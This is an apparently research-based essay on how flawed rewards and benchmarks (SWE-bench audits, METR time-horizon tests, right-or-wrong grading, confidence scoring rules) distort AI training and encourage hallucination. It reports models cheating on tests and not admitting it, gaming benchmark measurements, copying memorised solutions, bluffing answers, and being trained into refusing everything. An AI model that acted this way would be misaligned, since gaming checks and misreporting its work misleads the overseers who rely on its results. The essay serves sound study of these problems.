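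Occasional lucky guesses shouldn't mislead the training much. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Half the attempts at a set of problems use a sound method that works 90% of the time, and the other half use a guess that works 20% of the time. The average score is 0.55, so sound attempts score 0.35 above it on average and guesses 0.35 below. A lucky guess still gets full credit, unless the lab also rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, but over many problems training moves the model toward the sound method. The dangerous shortcuts are those that pass nearly every time, such as recalling a memorised answer or exploiting a flaw in the checker.

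Checking only the final answer doesn't work for proofs, where the reasoning is the answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to find faults in proofs and used its grades as the reward. But this verifier could itself earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low grade while inventing the faults, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

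Mang and colleagues used a similar remedy, a reward that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for the problem. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, their model found a correct and sound solution to 62.6% of them, up from 26.7% with final-answer rewards. DeepSeek's proof verifier appeared only ten months after R1, so the failure to check reasoning is unlikely to have caused a long delay.

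Training with verifiable rewards can also make a model's written reasoning matter less to its answer, which is more of a problem for monitoring the model than for its ability. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the model's answer changed. After training, the reasoning mattered less than before on 19 of 40 tasks, because the answer was in effect fixed before the model started writing. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer fixed the problem without reducing accuracy.

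### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests of code miss more than automatic checks of answers, because good code has to do more than produce the right output today. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests.

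METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept such changes. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

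That estimate already accounts for strict reviewing. The maintainers also rejected 32% of a sample of human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

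Some of the code was rejected for poor style, but some broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't take this as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one try and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Whether the gap is growing is more relevant to the slowdown claim than how large it is. If test scores rise faster than acceptance by maintainers, some of the apparent progress is only progress at passing tests. METR found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

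Code can also pass its tests and still be hard to change later. *SWE-CI* (2026) notes that a brittle fix with hard-coded values and a clean one may both pass. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues had AI agents extend code written by either a person or an agent. Both versions passed the tests for the original job. The agents did worse on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 13.1 points. The usual measures of messy code didn't explain the gap. Small differences in how the code handled errors and checked its inputs explained more of it.

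*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in October. The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers' changes. But two-thirds of the time, the agents' earlier changes had left the code failing tests from an earlier task. Where the code passed all of those tests and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. An automatic check can therefore detect most of the damage, and a lab could reward agents for avoiding it.

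Project size may explain some of the disagreement. Half of the projects Pan and colleagues used had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code, and awkward code does less harm in a small program. The largest drop in the earlier study came on a benchmark with long changes across several files.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed fair. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company investigated the slowdown.

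OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

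OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But they do mean that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, were flawed. If no model could pass those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Labs competing for the top score in early 2026 could then gain very little by making their models better at coding.

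Models could still score higher by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

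This is strong evidence that the scores had become misleading, but much weaker evidence that labs diverted effort to raising them. The problems and their solutions come from public projects that labs use as training data anyway, so a model could have memorised them without anybody trying to raise its score. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of memorisation.

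### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark, made less than five months earlier.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict or too weak, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed toward the wrong behaviour. In one task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly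 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

With a score of 80.3%, the model failed only 19.7% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. The exact figure depends on whose count of broken tasks is right.

| Who counted | Broken | Both broken and passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 7.7% (56 tasks) |
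| OpenAI's overall estimate | 30% | 10.3% (75 tasks) |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 14.4% (105 tasks) |

A broken task can understate the model's ability if its test is strict enough to fail good work, or overstate it if its test is weak enough to pass incomplete work. The engineers named weak tests more often than any other fault in tasks making up 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed tasks with other faults that make up at least another 5% of the benchmark. On these, it may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or seen the solution before.

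With 30% of tasks broken, a model that scored 80.3% could have passed anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound ones. At least part of the rise in the score was real, though. Even if the earlier model failed every broken task and the later one passed them all, that would account for only 30 of the 57 points gained, and the other 27 would have to come from sound tasks.

Copying may have contributed to those 27 points. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because, The Decoder reports, some models had found the correct solution in a project's history and copied it. A bad benchmark can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different benchmark, GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76, ahead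 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI therefore had some commercial reason to welcome the end of the benchmark, although its audit is detailed enough to be convincing anyway. In the same post, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities", which bears directly on the claim that effort is diverted. But OpenAI says only that this can happen, and gives no example of a project that it started or dropped because of a misleading score.

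A lab that modelled its training environments on popular evaluations might train on tasks like these, and each fault would do a different kind of harm. If a test is so strict that all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the lab wastes computing power but teaches the model nothing false. A weak test is worse because it rewards half-finished work as much as finished work, and half-finished work usually takes less effort to produce. A strict test that a few attempts pass by luck would teach the model to guess at unstated details. An audit of a lab's training tasks would therefore reveal more about lost progress than an audit of a public benchmark, but no lab has published one on this scale.

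### Eleven hours or 270

A model can also pass a sound test by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The test used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids as cheating, and it caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

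| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

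METR relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it, but METR says the review was about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. Training that rewards models for passing checks is a plausible cause, because a cheat that works in training earns the same reward as an honest solution. Neither AISI nor METR tested that explanation, however, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. Whatever the cause, a lab couldn't have used this test to find out whether a change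 to training had made Sol better at long tasks.

### Gains that disappear in new conditions

Scores can mislead in a similar way without any rule-breaking. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up small programs for graphics processors. In each round, a model proposed a new version of a program. The software measured the version's speed and accuracy in a few settings and kept it only if the score improved. After the search, Gallego measured the final program once in a setting the search had never used.

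The models achieved a gain of at least 5% in 53 searches, and in 16 of these the gain didn't carry over to the new setting. Nine of the 16 programs had special handling only for the measured settings. Claude made one program eight times as fast for what it called "the benchmark case" and about 10% slower for the held-out one. Two other programs gave wrong results in the new setting, and three relied on strategies that suited only the measured data. In the last two cases the missing gain was harmless, because the hardware was already close to its top speed in the new setting and no program could have run much faster.

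The models' instructions were to write programs that worked in general, but the search kept whichever programs scored best. Giving common cases special treatment is also ordinary engineering, and it is useful when the measured cases are the ones people run. It becomes a fault when the program has to work on other cases and nobody checks them.

In the remaining 37 searches, or 70%, the gain did carry over. Some programs ran 5 to 27 times as fast in the held-out setting, even though it used different underlying arithmetic. The 70% figure slightly overstates the models' success, because the instructions for three tasks had accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and four of the 37 programs contained code written specifically for it. When Gallego removed the hint and reran those tasks, the special code disappeared. Still, most of the effort to raise this score produced programs that were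 faster in general, which is a much better result than critics of benchmarks tend to assume.

### Using better models to repair the tests

OpenAI is fairly hopeful after its second audit because models can now read a task's instructions, run its tests and study failed attempts well enough to find faults that would once have cost too much to look for. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers agreed with 74% of the agents' judgments about what kind of fault a task had. DeepSeek had a similar experience with proofs. It replaced human experts completely with automatic labelling in the last two rounds of training its verifier, and spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with expert opinion.

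If this works as well for training tasks as for benchmarks, it weakens the claim that bad targets slow progress, because the same progress that exhausts a test also makes it easier to repair. OpenAI took eighteen months to give up on SWE-bench Verified and less than five months to withdraw its support for the successor, so labs had less time to waste pursuing the second faulty score.

The agents missed some faults, finding 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. The largest disagreement was about weak tests, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. Weak tests let a model score well with unfinished work, so a lab that left the repairs entirely to its agents would tend to keep the faults that inflate its models' scores. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the first filter had flagged, leaving the other 445 without close review.

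## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An automatic check that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one usually gives none for "I don't know" either, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a large part of why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

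*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, none in the right season. The paper argues that pretraining produces errors like these and that right-or-wrong grading then discourages developers from removing them.

### False statements from error-free text

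The pretraining result says roughly that writing only true statements is harder than recognising them. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are statements from the training text, all of them true, and the other half are random picks from a set E of plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

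err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. False statements make up half the test in equal shares, so each one the model wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to its test error. The model accepted that statement because it gave it a probability above 1/|E|, so the chance that the model writes it is at least twice what it adds to the test error.

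The other two terms come from true statements that are wrongly rejected because the model gives them a probability of at most 1/|E|. Suppose these make up 10% of the training text. About 10% of a calibrated model's output then also consists of statements with probabilities that low, and δ is the difference between the two shares. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are only |V| valid statements and each can contribute at most 1/|E| to it.

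The bound is therefore useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues cover multiple choice with a separate theorem.

The theorem also requires the model to be reasonably calibrated. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because if δ isn't zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the prediction loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated and predicts text poorly. The theorem therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, but may not apply after further training.

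Facts that follow no pattern are the clearest case. If s is the share of the N training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The paper's example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is approximate. With a billion examples and perfect calibration the formula guarantees about 19%, and with a million only about 8%.

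The model may well reproduce birthdays that appeared only once in its training text. Its errors come from people whose birthdays never appeared, and the share of facts that appeared only once is a good estimate of how often a new question will be about one of those people. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the text.

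Other errors occur because a model is poor at a task, and these can disappear as models improve. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Why a guess costs nothing

Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so a model that guesses a thousand birthdays scores, on average, nearly three points more than one that always answers "I don't know."

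The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. Suppose a lab uses DeepSeek's group comparison, and the model answers "I don't know" in 15 of 16 attempts at a problem and guesses in the other. If the guess is right, training makes guessing more likely. If it is wrong, it earns the same zero as the abstentions, so training doesn't discourage it.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025, to see how common such grading is. Nine mark each answer or requirement as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which developers often cite. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chatbot answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some factual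 errors gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer that looks helpful may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and gave 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, though a well-chosen one. The review shows what the scores reward, but it doesn't show that labs respond to those scores. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

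### A stated price for being wrong

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

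Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. The careful model responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The guessing model attempts all 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Careful model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
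| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

These guesses are right one time in ten, so any penalty above a ninth of a point per error reverses the ranking. But guessing can still raise a model's score if enough of the guesses are right. If the guessing model got 32 of the 40 right, it would score 68 at the 0.75 threshold and beat the careful model.

Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades, including on earlier versions of the American SAT and on India's engineering entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty will do worse under another. They want existing benchmarks to adopt these penalties, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

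### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows give scores calculated from the post's figures using the proposed penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
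| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The o4-mini model is slightly ahead on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With either penalty, the newer model scores much higher, but both models score below zero, so each would have done better by not answering any questions.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says a good model should have many correct answers and few incorrect ones. But developers often report only accuracy, so changing a benchmark's design may not help unless developers also change the number they advertise.

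The comparison doesn't show whether the newer model abstained because it knew less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*. They ran both models again, with and without an instruction to make their best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed about the same, at 20.2%.

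The newer model could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly as the older one, and ordinary grading had ranked it lower because it left more questions unanswered. The instruction made it answer about 62% more of the questions, and only about 9% of those extra answers were right, close to the one in ten in the invented example.

### What caution costs four leading models

The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores.

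| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The technique lowered GPT-5's share of right answers by 7 points and its share of wrong answers by about 30 points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a lab that judged the technique by accuracy would reject it for all four models.

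When the question stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the technique raised every model's score. It also helped slightly with no penalty, but in a modified form in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That result is therefore little evidence of whether abstaining improves scores.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still weren't cautious enough. Without the technique, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Changing the benchmark would reveal this overconfidence, but developers would still have to train it away.

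The instruction to guess also changed how models from different companies compared. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 in accuracy, 37% to 49%. When both models were told to make their best guess, the gap shrank from 12 points to 4. About two-thirds of the original gap therefore seems to have reflected willingness to guess rather than knowledge, though the researchers warn that they didn't set up the experiment to compare models.

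### Objections to the explanation

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that incentives can't be the real cause. They say a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, only continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it knows, so it can't tell when to abstain. They recommend their own "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the ones it can't confirm. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, though such a program can approve only claims that its store covers.

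They are right that grading isn't the original source of the errors, but Kalai and colleagues agree, and their first theorem shows that pretraining is a source. The stronger claim, that a model can't tell when to abstain, fits the evidence badly. GPT-5-mini declined more than half the questions on SimpleQA and answered nearly all of them when told to guess. The extra answers were right 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it had chosen to give. If its refusals had nothing to do with what it knew, the two rates would have been about the same.

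In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly ten smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, favoured starting an answer over starting a refusal just before they began each reply. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, this preference was stronger for the answerable question 81% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. Yet the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

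The researchers traced this to parts of the network that push early toward answering. Other parts later push toward abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program trained on these internal signals was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own leanings at choosing whether to answer or abstain. So the models have some of the information they need but don't fully use it, and better training could help. But the signal is far from perfect, and many of the test questions were unanswerable because a passage left something out. That kind of omission may be easier to detect than a gap in the model's own knowledge, such as an obscure date.

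Others object that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is a set of correct answers on which every model fails at least once. The proof takes each model in turn and defines the correct answer to one question as something other than that model's answer.

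Kalai and colleagues answer this kind of argument with a counterexample. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood. The inevitability proof applies to this program only if "I don't know" counts as a failure, and the proposed scoring rule is meant to end that practice. Mohsin and colleagues themselves list right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination.

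A more practical objection is that users might dislike confidence thresholds. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay published by Live Science, the academic Wei Xing accepts that the thresholds would reduce hallucination but expects them to spoil the product, because people want a confident answer to any question. Xing adds that checking confidence takes much more computation than guessing, even as chips get cheaper. The technique in the 2026 paper needs two answers and a comparison for every question, which supports his point about computation.

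His first point is weaker as an argument against changing benchmarks. A benchmark can test several thresholds, including zero, and a company can still choose how cautious its product should be. A developer can also state the stakes in a model's instructions after release, an approach that *I-CALM* (2026) tested. It is harder to know what to do when nobody states a threshold, as in most real conversations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede that sorting every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know" ignores useful hedges such as "probably in autumn".

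### Whether benchmarks have changed

The main benchmarks have changed little. The April 2026 version of the paper still lists the same ten and describes accuracy as a dominant headline measure. None of the ten appears to have added an error penalty to its main score by late 2026, but this conclusion rests on a lack of announcements, and a new survey might find exceptions.

Kalai and colleagues point to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report Anthropic published with the model. It used a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Some newer benchmarks also penalise errors, but according to the 2025 paper, adding separate tests would not be enough.

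The response has been uneven, even across OpenAI's own models. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so a lab can accept a worse score in exchange for fewer errors. But in spring 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, one of the newer tests, and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions and declined only about 6%.

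### Truthfulness and capability

Common scoring rules discourage truthfulness because they rank a model that bluffs above an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Their effect on capability is less clear. In the 100-question example, both models know 60 answers, and penalizing wrong answers wouldn't increase that number. Raising accuracy by adding knowledge or improving reasoning also removes some hallucinations, as the letter-counting example shows.

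Right-or-wrong grading could still slow research by leading a lab to pick the wrong model. A team choosing between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy alone would have picked o4-mini, which knew no more and made far more errors. Guessing may also do more damage in long tasks, where a model that invents a detail early on can waste all the work that follows. But a lab can easily avoid picking the wrong model by counting wrong answers separately or telling every model to guess, without waiting for public benchmarks to change.

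## Objectives that reward capability and truthfulness together

An error penalty discourages wild guesses, but it only trains a model when to answer. With a 75% confidence threshold, a model answers whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, and the user can't tell which. A better objective would also reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately. It would still have to reward correct answers, or a model that got everything wrong could earn full marks by reporting no confidence in any of its answers. It would also have to be hard to game, a requirement that several plausible formulas fail.

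### Paying for an honest probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they state the true probability. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. It penalises a forecast by

(q − c)²

where q is the stated probability of rain and c is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecaster can't do better on average than to say 70%.

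For a language model, q is the model's stated confidence in its answer and c is 1 if the answer is right. But the penalty alone is a terrible objective, because a model can avoid it completely by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried training a model this way, and its accuracy fell to zero. Their own method adds a point for a correct answer:

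reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1. With zero confidence, either earns 0.

Suppose the model has a chance p of being right. Its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets its highest expected reward, p², by reporting its true chance of being right. With a 60% chance, its expected reward is 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports certainty. If it finds a better answer with a 70% chance, the expected reward for honest reporting rises to 0.49. Better answers and honest confidence therefore both raise the expected reward, and the model never gains by giving a worse answer on purpose.

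The squaring has a drawback for capability, though, because it gives very little reward for the first signs of progress on hard problems. Raising the chance of solving a problem from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, both improvements add 0.10.

Giving correctness more weight fixes most of this. If a right answer earns 2 points instead of 1, an honest model's expected reward becomes p + p², so raising p from 0 to 10% adds 0.11. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a weight above 1 for a related reason. With a weight of 1, a model that is always wrong and reports this gets no training signal to improve.

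### Penalties that pay for wrong answers

The squared penalty isn't the only proper scoring rule. A logarithmic one adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, much like the loss in pretraining. An honest model then expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The table compares this with the squared penalty, and with a version that doubles the squared penalty.

| Chance of being right | Squared | Logarithmic | Squared, doubled |
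|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence loses 0.19 on average. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, such as "banana", and report zero confidence, which loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that the deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. With the doubled squared penalty, the threshold is 50%.

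Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family with each reward. On difficult mathematics problems, accuracy was 39% to 53% with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, depending on the difficulty, and practically zero with either the logarithmic or the doubled penalty. On factual questions with some of the evidence missing, the logarithmic penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on the easiest third and from 21% to 2% on the hardest. The model had started to answer some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0.

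Training doesn't always produce the behaviour a reward encourages. Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic penalty on factual questions and, despite its bad incentive, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the squared penalty. Tan and colleagues designed several rewards that provably give no incentive for wrong answers. Most preserved accuracy, but one lowered it from 53% to 33% on the easiest mathematics problems. The proof describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find.

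### What honest confidence cost in accuracy

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. In a separate run, they trained the model on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means 37 percentage points.

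| Training questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than one point on the kind of question the model had trained on. On other tests, accuracy rose in one run and fell in the other. Calibration improved everywhere, but on unfamiliar tests the model's confidence was still wrong by more than 20 points. A newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved less on HotpotQA, from 0.36 to 0.23.

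Calibrated confidence can also make a model more accurate. When the team sampled several answers to each question and weighted the votes by stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with a plain majority vote. The method took more computation because the model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, which lengthened its replies from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, replies were 113 tokens long and the calibration error was 0.09.

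### Training a model to refuse

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize errors. A lab could instead train a model directly on these penalties, but this can teach the model to refuse everything.

Che and colleagues explain that if most answers lose points, training makes the model less likely to answer even easy questions, because the same parameters handle every question. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a point, so training no longer encourages it to answer. Labs usually add a safeguard that pulls a model back toward its original behaviour, but this pull also fades as answers become rare. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress.

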